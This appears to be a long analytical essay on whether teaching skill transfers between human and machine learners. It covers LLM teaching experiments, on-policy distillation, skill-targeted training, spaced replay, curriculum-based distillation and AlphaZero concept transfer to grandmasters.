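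Newer models seem better at inferring what a student knows, at least in a puzzle. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To mentalise is to reason about what is in someone else's mind. The task came from an earlier study of people, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*.

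A learner moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the path the learner took, and can reveal one connection. In an example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Revealing a connection from the second circle to one worth 3 raises the learner's next total to 6, while revealing a connection to a circle worth 0 leaves it at 4.

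The path is evidence of what the learner knows. The learner always takes the best route it knows, so it can't have known about the connection to the circle worth 3. The ideal, or Bayes-optimal, teacher applies this reasoning to every set of connections K that the learner might know, and values revealing a connection x at

U(x) = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K + x) − V(K)]

V(K) is the most points a learner can collect if it knows only the connections in K. The value of a lesson is therefore the gain averaged over everything the learner might already know. A teacher using a simpler method could ignore the path and reveal whichever connection joins the circles with the most points.

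Harootonian and colleagues ran each model many times through 40 networks. Most models scored close to the ideal teacher, and the ideal teacher's formula explained most models' choices better than any of the simpler rules. People varied more in the earlier study, where some participants' choices fitted mentalising and others' fitted shortcuts that take less effort. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a learner's mind may take less effort for a language model than for a person.

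They then tried to improve the teaching with scaffolding, an extra step before each lesson. Some teachers had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after the exercise stopped. The models marked sensible connections but did not reliably teach better afterwards. Several models taught worse when they had to mark connections to the circles with the most points instead. As with GPT-4 and ATOM's diagnosis, having the right information about the student did not guarantee a better lesson.

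Harootonian and colleagues warn that a good fit to the formula does not prove that a model represents what the learner knows. The model may have learned a shortcut from paths and points to good choices during training, and they propose networks designed to make such shortcuts fail. An agent gains from a good choice however it makes that choice, so for the no-use claim, the difference between using a shortcut and representing the learner's knowledge matters only when the learner changes. A shortcut that works for a learner who plans perfectly may fail for one who plans badly.

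The learner here was a program that plans perfectly with what it knows. Unlike a person, it doesn't forget, get discouraged or misread the question. The results are therefore good evidence that language models can take a student into account when they teach, but weak evidence about teaching suited to humans.

### What carries over to a different learner

The formula for machine teaching covers every learner because it leaves the learner, A, unspecified, so whoever uses it has to specify A. Zhu acknowledges this in the talk, adding that a human student requires a cognitive model, although a "good enough" one will do. If A is Duolingo's half-life model of vocabulary, the optimisation produces a schedule of reviews, but if A is a program that stores each word in a file, it schedules none. The shared formula is therefore no evidence that what a tutor knows about human forgetting would help anyone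 teach a program.

Basu and Christensen argue in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* that machine learning has excellent methods for finding the boundary between two categories, including methods for choosing which examples to learn from, but that these reveal little about how to teach the boundary to a person.

Another weakness of the one-skill view is that teachers can share a purpose without sharing an ability. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), a review of teaching across species, criticises traditional accounts for confusing the purpose of teaching, which is to promote learning in others, with how a teacher achieves it. Some animals teach by following simple rules and may not need to reason about their pupils' minds. Among machines, ATOM and GPT-4 helped people about equally but seem to have done so by different means.

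Human teachers provide some evidence on whether teaching skill transfers from one kind of learner to another. Most adults have long practice at explaining things to other people, but Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, found that people often do not choose the best sequence of examples for a machine. If teaching were a single skill, they should have done better. A defender of the one-skill view could reply that they lacked only a good model of the machine.

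Two parts of the procedure should carry over. One is probing, in which the teacher asks a question chosen to distinguish between possible learners. The other is the search for the best lesson, which is hard even when the teacher knows the learner perfectly. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to set cover, a standard problem with no known method that is both fast and exact in every case. A better search method could help teachers of both people and programs. Diagnosis also seems useful to AI agents, since *Teaching the Harness* (2026) reports that a learner model changes which procedure a teacher gives an agent.

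Better search would probably improve human tutoring less than better models of students would. Zhu and colleagues describe the need for accurate cognitive models of each learning task as a challenge for education, and researchers can build those models only by studying people. If most future improvement in tutors comes from such models, skill at teaching people could still have less use elsewhere, even though the teaching procedure applies to any learner.

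How well the case for a single teaching skill holds depends on how many human limits other learners share. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners who make mistakes when drawing conclusions from examples. It lists people and language models that learn from a few examples in a prompt as two important kinds. A tutor that had learned to choose examples that work despite a person's reasoning errors might therefore do better with a language model too. To find out, researchers could train a teacher only on human students, then test it with programs as students and compare it with an equally knowledgeable model that had never taught anyone.

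## Training one model from another

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, has given AI developers a lot of practice at teaching students that are not human. If distillation works much better when the teacher model knows about its student, improving a tutor's skill at diagnosis could also help laboratories build models faster, which would count against the no-acceleration claim. If that knowledge makes no difference, the skill might serve only people.

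### Learning from the teacher's text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes solutions to thousands of problems, and developers adjust the student until it gives a high probability to each token of those solutions. In a variant, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every token, so it also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable.

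The teacher needs no information about the student for this, and one file of solutions can serve any number of students. But during training the student always continues from the teacher's text, which is mostly correct, while in use it has to continue from its own. If it starts its answer to 81 − 38 with a 5 instead of a 4, it has had no practice at recovering, because the teacher never made that mistake, and one mistake tends to lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it as a substantial obstacle to passing on reasoning ability.

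### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student do the writing:

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem, mistakes included.
2. The teacher reads the solution and works out, at each position, what probabilities it would have given to the next token.
3. Developers adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
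4. The student tries more problems, so the feedback keeps up with its current mistakes.

The usual measure of the gap at position t, as *OPRD* (2026) writes it, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_t = Σ p_t(v) × ln[p_t(v) / q_t(v)]

Here p_t(v) is the student's probability for token v, q_t(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D_t is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training minimizes the sum of D_t over all positions.

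Suppose the student answers 81 − 38 one digit at a time, and only two digits are likely at each position. It writes 5 and then 7.

| Position | Digit | Student's p | Teacher's q | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.03 |
| First | 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Second, after a 5 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Second, after a 5 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.16 |

The divergence is 1.70 at the first digit and 0.37 at the second, for a total of 2.07. Training reduces the first-digit divergence mainly by moving probability from 5 to 4.

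Summing over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens takes a lot of computation, so developers often score only the token the student wrote. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the score ln q − ln p. Writing 5 scores ln(0.05/0.75) = −2.71, which makes the student less likely to write 5 next time, and writing 4 scores +1.34. Weighted by how often the student writes each digit, these scores average −1.70, which is the divergence with its sign reversed.

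The second digit shows a weakness of the method. Once the student has written 5, no second digit can make the answer right, and this teacher gives 7 and 3 equal probability. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the teacher gives no continuation a high probability. The teacher then only discourages what the student was going to write, without favoring anything better.

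The order of p and q in the formula also affects what the student learns. Swapping them gives the forward divergence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the forward divergence leaves the student spreading its probability over more options than the reverse form does.

On-policy distillation is now a common way to build AI systems. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or something close to it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* matched a result of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from whether its attempts succeed. Distillation probably needs less compute because the teacher marks every token, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large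 Language Models* (2026) calls a dense reward, while reinforcement learning gives one mark for a whole solution, based on its final answer. But the two models must share a vocabulary, and a large teacher has to process everything the student writes.

In this ordinary form, the teacher has no learner model, so it responds to the text so far without estimating what the student knows or tends to get wrong. It also has less need to guess, because the training software can read the student's probabilities directly, while a human tutor has to infer a faulty rule from the answer 57. The saving that Thinking Machines Lab reports therefore came from a method that doesn't diagnose the student's errors.

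### Teachers that follow the student into error

Several groups found in 2026 that reading the student's text can mislead the teacher. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a single model as both student and teacher, but showed the teacher a worked solution in English. In one Korean example, the student wrote that a dodecagon has ten sides. At the 36th token and again at the 180th, the teacher preferred the digit that would have corrected 10 to 12. By the 314th token, after the student had repeated the error, the teacher preferred the wrong digit too.

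A problem in Swahili shows the same thing in final answers. Each number in the sequence 3, 9, 27, 81 is three times the one before, and the correct answer is 81 − 3 = 78. The student tripled 3 instead of 27, so it got 9 instead of 81 and answered 9 − 3 = 6. When Cho and colleagues had the teacher take over after 600 or 700 tokens, the teacher corrected the mistake and answered 78, but when it took over after 768 tokens, it answered 6.

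They repeated this test across ten languages, using only problems that the teacher solved on its own and the student got wrong. The teacher recovered less often when it had to continue from more of the student's faulty text, even when it was given the worked solution. The teacher's probabilities also moved towards the student's sooner in languages with less training text, such as Swahili and Telugu.

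*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher model's advantage disappears when it has to continue a student model's work. The teacher was a finished version of a small Qwen3 model, and the student was the same model before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, the teacher solved 61.0% from scratch and the student solved 12.5%. The teacher solved 28.9% when it had to finish solutions that the student had half written, and 22.4% when the student had written nine-tenths of the solution.

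A student that finishes its own partial solutions should still score 12.5% on average, because it is continuing as it would have anyway. The teacher's lead over the student therefore shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9 when the student has already written nine-tenths of the solution. By the same reasoning, a teacher finishing its own partial solutions should lose little, so its score probably falls because another model wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether text from an unrelated model would lower the score as much.

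### Preparing the teacher

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by training the teacher first. They had the student attempt each training problem, cut the attempt off at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length, and had the teacher finish it. The teacher could correct the student's reasoning or abandon it, and reinforcement learning rewarded it whenever the final answer was correct. They then ran ordinary on-policy distillation with the newly trained teacher.

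| Share of the student's solution already written | Teacher's accuracy before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The prepared teacher taught better even though it had become worse at solving problems alone. Its student reached 35.3%, against 31.5% with the original teacher. A third teacher had the same amount of extra training but always started from the bare problem, and its student reached only 32.0%. The gain therefore did not come from greater subject knowledge.

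In another pairing, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) taught one with 1.5 billion. The original teacher raised its student from 29.6% to 30.2%, while the prepared teacher raised it to 33.2%. Most of that improvement did not depend on knowledge of the student, because a teacher given the same amount of ordinary extra training raised the student to 32.4%. In a third pairing, preparation added 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as an established improvement because they ran each experiment only once.

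Ma and colleagues developed a similar method, Prep-OPD. Their teacher was another Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and their main student had 1.7 billion. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the teacher's accuracy from 57.8% to 61.6% when it worked alone, but only from 53.7% to 54.2% when it continued from the student's text. Training the teacher on the student's unfinished solutions raised its accuracy at continuing them to 56.7%.

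Prep-OPD also lets the teacher intervene while the student is writing. If the teacher's most likely next token is one that signals a second thought, and no such token is among the student's five likeliest, the teacher writes a short passage before the student resumes. Average scores on eight mathematics tests were:

- 22.5% for the untrained student;
- 39.4% after on-policy distillation from the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning;
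- 41.3% with the prepared teacher instead;
- 45.4% with the ordinary teacher, but with interventions;
- 47.7% with the prepared teacher and interventions.

The full method gained 8.3 points over ordinary distillation, about 6 from the interventions and 2.3 from preparing the teacher. The 2.3-point gain looks reliable, since the prepared teacher stayed ahead by about the same margin when Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other random seeds.

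It is less clear that the teacher learned about a particular student. Ma and colleagues reused the teacher for a student with 0.6 billion parameters whose text it had never seen, and that student also scored 1.2 points higher than with the best rival method. The two students belong to the same model family and may make similar mistakes, which could explain the result. But the teacher may instead have learned to recover from a bad start, no matter who wrote it. That skill would be useful in autonomous operation, where an agent has to continue from its own earlier errors or another agent's half-finished work.

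Cho and colleagues did not change the teacher but restricted when the student learns from it. They compare the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student wrote with the student's own. A ratio of 0.5 means the teacher's are half as high on average, and a ratio near 1 means the two agree. They could agree because the student is right or because the teacher is continuing the student's error. Training therefore ignores everything after the point where the ratio stays above 0.9 for four positions in a row, typically 7 to 10% of the way through the solution. It also discards the whole attempt if the teacher can't reach the right answer from that point.

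When each solution was cut off at its own point, the smallest model tested averaged 11.6% accuracy across ten languages, compared with 10.0% when the student learned from whole solutions. Keeping the first tenth of every solution gave 10.7%, so choosing the cut-off separately for each solution added about one point.

### Finding the missing skill

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) describes STAT, a method that identifies what the student doesn't know, which none of these teachers has to do. It starts from a list of mathematical skills, such as solving equations and modular arithmetic, and a record of which training problems use each one. The student answered 1,000 test questions that were kept out of the final scoring, and separate software marked each step to find the questions the student struggled with. For those questions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI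 model, read the student's answer and labelled the missing skills. The result is a learner model in the full sense, a profile of how often this student fails at each skill. Developers use it to select existing problems or generate new ones.

One student model had to find a constant k in a question about an ellipse. It handled the geometry correctly, but made an error in the last equation and concluded that any value of k would work. A method that looks for similar problems produced another question about ellipses, while STAT produced the exercise the student needed, which was on solving an equation.

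The student with the largest gain was a Llama model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, which started at 44.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems. Its scores after training were:

- 44.8% on the original training problems;
- 46.0% on problems similar to those it had found difficult;
- 51.5% on problems that exercise its missing skills.

The most common gaps were in basic algebra and arithmetic, even though the models had already trained extensively on such problems. These were not the most frequent skills in the training set, so more training on the same mixture would not have targeted them.

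He and colleagues also argue that the teacher need not be much stronger than the student. GPT-4o-mini scores 69.1% on MATH, and one of its students, a Qwen model, scored 55.8% before the training. Training on problems chosen for the skills it lacked raised the student's score to 58.4%, while ordinary training on the same source of problems, with solutions rewritten by the teacher, raised it to 56.6%. Diagnosis therefore added only about two points for the student closest to its teacher. He and colleagues suggest that a model might diagnose and teach itself, but they did not test this.

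The diagnosis was also rough. Labels from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched only 43% of the skills GPT-4o-mini had named in the same answers, and GPT-4o-mini confirmed only 70% of its own labels on review. A profile built from hundreds of answers can still be useful even if many of the labels are wrong, because scattered errors partly cancel out. They cancel out much less when a tutor has only a few worksheets from one child.

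### When the teacher has seen the answer

Giving a teacher model more information can make it worse at teaching. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, again used one model as both student and teacher. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 76.4% of 725 problems unaided, 95.9% when shown the full solution and 99.4% when shown a plan of the solution. Students distilled from these better-informed teachers scored between 56% and 63% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 66% for the model before distillation. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to between one and three problems. On a broader set of four competitions, a student of the teacher with full solutions scored 65.9%, the same as before training.

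Du and colleagues picked positions where the teacher disagreed strongly with the student and had the teacher write a few more tokens, to see what it was encouraging. In the teacher's first 16 tokens, they counted 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 explicit references to the hidden solution. The teacher was rewarding the students for relying on a document they would never see. The students learned to refer to a solution too, and some wrote about "the given solution" in tests that didn't include one.

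The remedy was to show the teacher less. Du and colleagues broke each solution into steps, noted which steps depend on which, and checked how far the student's own attempt had got. The teacher then saw only those steps and the next ones the student was ready for. They also weighted the feedback at points of strong disagreement by

w = (L/β) × e^(1 − L/β)

L measures how improbable the teacher's next few tokens are under the student model, and β is the value of L that gets full weight. With β = 1, tokens get the full weight of 1 when the student gives them a typical probability of about 0.37. The weight falls to about 0.03 at a typical probability of 0.99, where the student has little to learn, and to 0.2 at 0.02, where the teacher is probably drawing on the hidden solution. In a check of some 15,000 passages of a few tokens each, the teacher was drawing on the hidden solution in 91% of those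 with L of 4 or more.

The full method scored 72.5% on the four competitions, and the best rival scored 68.4%. On three of them, just hiding the later steps raised the score from 62.2% to 68.9%.

This is close to solution leakage, where a human tutor gives away the answer. It weakens one step in the case that teaching serves only people, which was the claim that skill at withholding answers is useless outside human teaching. A developer can use that skill when training a model. The reason for withholding answers is also partly the same, since a child who has relied on a tutor's answers has a similar problem in an exam.

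### An algorithm as teacher

Good teaching depends on more than knowledge of the student or general ability. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with a very simple program as teachers. The task was to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an agent's request. Ten facts describe each request, and the student has to find a set of them that is sufficient to determine the decision and includes no unnecessary facts. For a blocked email, the set might be that it contains a password and that the address is public. The student never sees the policy, but can test whether a set of facts is sufficient.

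The program starts with all ten facts and tries dropping each in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. It always succeeds, and it takes ten tests. Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of one small Qwen model on 148 written-out runs of this program, and other copies on 148 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, keeping only runs that ended in a correct answer. On 64 test cases, the copies trained on the program's runs were right 68.8% of the time and those trained on the Claude models' runs 53.1%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11). On 120 cases, the difference was 17.5 points and very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The copies trained on the program's runs also did better in each of three repetitions of the training.

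The program has no learner model and could not hold a conversation, so its advantage was probably that it does the same thing every time, which is easy for a small model to copy. But its students copied the routine too literally and could not adapt it to a new problem. On three public policies that they had not trained on, the program's students still made ten tests when there were only three facts to consider. The ranking also reversed, with the frontier models' students finding the exact answer more often in all three repetitions (50%, 58% and 54%, against 40%, 56% and 44%). Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training on the task but was instructed to drop unnecessary facts, was right in all 47 cases.

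### What diagnosis is worth to AI developers

This evidence contradicts the most literal version of the no-acceleration claim. STAT improved models by diagnosing them, and Du and colleagues did so by tracking each student's progress. Both methods are forms of student-aware teaching, and both help people build AI systems.

The effect is small so far, though. Student-aware methods scored about one to seven points higher than the best comparable method, in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, nearly always on mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any advantage over running ordinary distillation for longer. Ma and colleagues' best student needed 16.4 hours of processor time, against 18.8 for a slightly weaker rival, but that comparison leaves out the processor time spent preparing the teacher. A large saving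 would seriously damage the no-acceleration claim, and on-policy distillation itself comes much closer to one than any of the diagnostic methods built on it.

Diagnosis could matter more when a laboratory trains its strongest model, because there is no stronger model to teach it. If a model of similar ability can find a student's weak skills, as the results for STAT's Qwen student tentatively suggest, the laboratory could use that diagnosis to improve its best model. None of these experiments has shown this with a leading model.

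### Whether any of this concerns human learners

The students in these experiments were all programs, and none of the methods deals with forgetting, limited attention or discouragement. He and colleagues took the idea of targeting weak skills from education research, and others have based distillation methods on classroom theories. But the methods depend on things that no children's tutor has, such as thousands of attempts on demand and the exact probability of each word the pupil might write next. A defender of the no-use claim can fairly say that better timing of vocabulary practice would not improve any of them.

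Tutoring children and training models share two skills. One is distinguishing the topic of a question from the skill the student lacks, as with the ellipse. A good tutor does this when a child gets a word problem about money wrong because he can't borrow in subtraction. The other is judging which step a student is ready for and revealing nothing beyond it. If a company made its tutor generally better at either skill, a laboratory could plausibly use the improvement to train models. If the company improved the tutor by collecting data on which mistakes children make, that would help a laboratory only to the extent that models make the same mistakes.

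Zhang et al. and Ma et al. train a teacher to continue from a student's faulty reasoning and reward it for finishing the solution correctly. A human tutor probably needs to work from a student's faulty reasoning too, but a tutor trained with this reward would become very good at taking over the child's subtraction and writing down 43, rather than at teaching the child to do it.

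## Whether methods built for human learners also help models

Researchers designed most of the training methods in the last section for models from the start. A narrower test of the claim is whether techniques that teachers devised because people forget, get overloaded or aren't ready for a topic also improve machine learning. If they do, that would weaken even the more limited claim that skills such as timing practice and pacing explanations serve only people. Researchers have recently tried three such techniques on language models: spacing out review, putting easy material first, and requiring mastery before progress.

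### Spaced review

A tutor brings a topic back after some days because a person's memory of it fades with time, roughly along the half-life curve that Duolingo used. A trained model left on a disk for a year will answer just as it did before. It forgets when developers train it further, because the new training alters the parameters that stored the old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old training data in with the new.

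Developers normally pick the old examples at random. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) instead picked them with SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for people who study with flashcards. The learner grades each recall from 0 to 5. A card returns one day after the first success and six days after the second. After that, the algorithm multiplies the gap by an "ease factor" that starts at 2.5, so a card that always earns a 4 returns after gaps of 1, 6, 15 and 38 days. A 5 raises the ease factor, a 3 lowers it, and anything below 3 also resets the gap to one day.

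Atreya and colleagues treated each passage of training text as a card and counted training steps instead of days. They graded each card by the passage's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. They tested TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on questions about old and updated Wikipedia articles. All three replay methods had a target of one old passage in every five.

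| Training | Correct on old articles | Correct on new articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New passages only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Hardest passages first | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Spaced review | 49.0% | about 20% |

On Wikipedia, spaced review preserved far more old knowledge than random replay. But its average score over old and new questions was 34.6%, close to the 33.1% from always choosing the hardest passages without a schedule. So the schedule mostly preserved old knowledge while reducing new learning. On a similar test about computer code, spaced review did better than choosing the hardest passages on both old and new questions.

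The 49% may also be partly luck. When Atreya and colleagues raised the share of old passages from 20% to 35%, accuracy on old articles dropped to 23.4%, and even with 95% old passages it was only 27.4%. It is hard to see why a model trained almost entirely on old material should remember so much less of it. The questions were multiple choice. If they had the usual four options, guessing would score 25%, so some of the models may have lost both the facts and the ability to answer in the required format.

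A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a smaller but more believable result. Its accuracy on old articles was 50.2% before the training, 43.0% after training on new passages only, 46.2% after random replay and 51.6% after spaced review. On a separate test of school mathematics, it scored 77.6% before the training, 38.8% after new passages only, 6.8% after random replay and 76.7% after spaced review. The differences in mathematics are very large, but Atreya and colleagues trained only one model per method for this comparison and have not tested an explanation for why random replay lowered the mathematics score more than no replay.

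Training steps are a rough substitute for days, since one step may change a model a lot and another hardly at all. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures time by how far the model's parameters have moved. One "model day" is the total movement during the first 24 steps on a new task. The model reviews its old tasks after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 model days, intervals taken from human study schedules. If later steps move the parameters half as far, a model day lasts 48 steps.

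Feng and colleagues taught a small Qwen3 model one task after another. Its final score, averaged over three sets of tasks, was 30.5 without protection against forgetting, 54.8 with replay at fixed intervals and 61.5 with FOREVER. A model that trained on all the tasks together scored 67.8, which is treated as a ceiling. FOREVER also limits how far the parameters can move during a review, so timing doesn't explain the whole gain. FOREVER scored only 1.2 points higher than an earlier method based on the same forgetting curve.

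Spaced review does seem to help models, although *MSSR* (2026), which describes a related method, says its use for deciding when language models review old data is still limited. The researchers borrowed a rule for dividing a limited amount of review among items that are forgotten at different speeds. They used hardly any facts about human memory, since the grades came from the model's own errors and Feng and colleagues had to redefine what counted as a day. A company that invented a better scheduling algorithm for its tutor might therefore help an AI laboratory, but better data on how fast children forget French words probably would not.

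### Easy material first, and mastery before progress

Teachers put easy material first partly because working memory is small. A child who can borrow in subtraction without effort can give more attention to the rest of a word problem. A network in training has no comparable working memory to overload, and developers usually shuffle its examples. The case for curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones, rests on how networks learn from errors. An example far beyond the network's ability produces a large error, and so a large change in the parameters, but gives little useful information about what the network should do instead.

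In mastery learning, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom described in 1968, pupils take a test after each unit. Those who pass move on, while the others get more teaching on what they missed, because later units build on earlier ones. For a model, the concern is that training on a new skill will interfere with one it has only partly learned.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, turned both ideas into a form of distillation. (They are not the group that developed STAT.) They also drew on Vygotsky's idea about tasks just beyond a learner's reach. A large model, such as OpenAI's o1, writes the training material for a small one in three stages:

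1. **Diagnosis.** The teacher divides a subject into about 30 topics, and both models take a test on each. A topic counts as a gap if the student's score is more than 30% below the teacher's, for example 54% against 90%.
2. **Ordering.** The student learns prerequisites first. It must reach 90% of the teacher's score on every topic in a unit before it starts the next, and if it falls short, the teacher writes simpler examples on its weak points.
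3. **Adaptation.** The teacher writes in short sentences and small steps, begins with small numbers, and introduces abstract ideas through concrete ones, such as a derivative through a car's speedometer.

The method has to work out which topics are prerequisites. It compares the student's score on topic B while topic A is still weak (a) with its score on B once it has mastered A (b), and treats A as a prerequisite if

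(b − a) / b > 0.3

If the student solves 36% of quadratic equations before it has mastered linear ones and 60% afterwards, the result is 0.4, so linear equations come first. This test is weak because a student in training tends to improve at everything, so its score on a skill may rise between the two measurements even if that skill has nothing to do with the one it mastered in between.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model taught by o1 improved from 37.2% to 55.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 22.5% to 40.6% on HumanEval, a programming test. The best of eight other methods reached 52.0% and 33.4%.

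These numbers need independent confirmation, because the paper's tables contain patterns that real training runs would almost never produce. When He, Chen and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter student with one of 7 billion, the GSM8K score rose by exactly 4.20 points in all ten rows, which cover the untrained student and nine training methods. On HumanEval, all ten rows rose by exactly 3.20. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter student with a different teacher have the same scores to two decimal places on eight of nine tests. The cause could be a mistake in compiling the tables. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiments.

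The same caution applies to the ablations, in which He, Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. For the smaller Qwen student, they report:

| Version | Following instructions | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.2 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| No diagnosis | 36.7 | 54.2 | 39.9 |
| Topics in random order | 37.0 | 51.7 | 40.2 |
| No extra examples after a failed test | 37.4 | 53.2 | 39.9 |
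| No adaptation | 37.6 | 54.7 | 36.5 |

At face value, topic order matters most in mathematics and adaptation in programming, each adding about 4 points. Mastery has a smaller effect. Students passed 86 to 92% of topics at the first attempt, so they seldom needed the extra examples, but the mathematics score was 2.6 points lower without them. Diagnosis, the part most like a tutor's work with an individual child, added only about 1.5 points in following instructions and in mathematics, and less than 1 point in programming.

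The adaptation stage uses short sentences and everyday analogies, which look like concessions to human readers. If these produced the benefit of adaptation, that would be the strongest evidence against the view that human-fitted teaching is useless to models. But the same stage also imposes a uniform format, keeps the problems small and discards solutions that fail a check. He, Chen and colleagues removed all of this together, so the short sentences and analogies may have contributed nothing.

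Some terms borrowed from human teaching mean something different when applied to models. "Cognitive load" in people is about how many items they can hold in mind, but managing it for the model means starting with two equations instead of five, which amounts to putting easy problems first. "Mastery" for the model means coming close to the teacher's score, so if the teacher solves 40% of the problems on a topic, a student that solves 36% has mastered it. Under Bloom's idea, a school would set the standard in advance, regardless of how well the teacher does.

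The resemblance to Vygotsky's idea is even looser. A formula is supposed to prevent each unit from being much harder than the last, but it measures difficulty by the student's score and limits how much that score may rise from one unit to the next. Since a higher score means easier material, the formula as printed prevents the next unit from being much easier and sets no limit on how much harder it can be. Either the printed formula contains an error that is not in the code, or the method worked without this part of the theory.

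He, Chen and colleagues say the gains come from a better sequence of training data, "not from human-like cognition". This fits the no-use claim reasonably well, because the small model benefits from being taught and does not need to teach anyone. It fits the no-acceleration claim less well. After the researchers added examples of tool use to the course, the small Qwen model's score on τ-Bench, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers, rose from 41.2 to 55.6. The best rival scored 52.5. If that result holds up, classroom ideas can help developers build better agents.

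Methods built for human learners may still matter less than the choice of example problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the full course raised the small Qwen model's score from 2.1% to 6.3%, while the best competing method reached 5.5%. When He, Chen and colleagues started from a better set of 3,000 example problems, the same course produced a score of 27.5%.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

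AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack, and taught some of them first to another network and then to four grandmasters. The final journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

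AlphaZero explores many lines of play from a position and prefers one of them. At each move, its network represents the board as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every move they compared. Such a v measures something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds something that AlphaZero avoids. Each v is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy the same condition become puzzles that illustrate it. To avoid rediscovering the basics, they searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

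They then checked whether a machine student could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's puzzles. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It learned more from these puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, it applied the concept as well as versions that had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. However, the finished program it imitated had already gone through the long training.

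This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to choosing a student network that had not yet learned the concept. Many candidates may have dropped out because no such student was available, so 97.6% is not the share of concepts that a network failed to learn.

Schut and colleagues then screened for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 they started with.

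#### What the grandmasters learned

The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles alone. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without an explanation in words or a label for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

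| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
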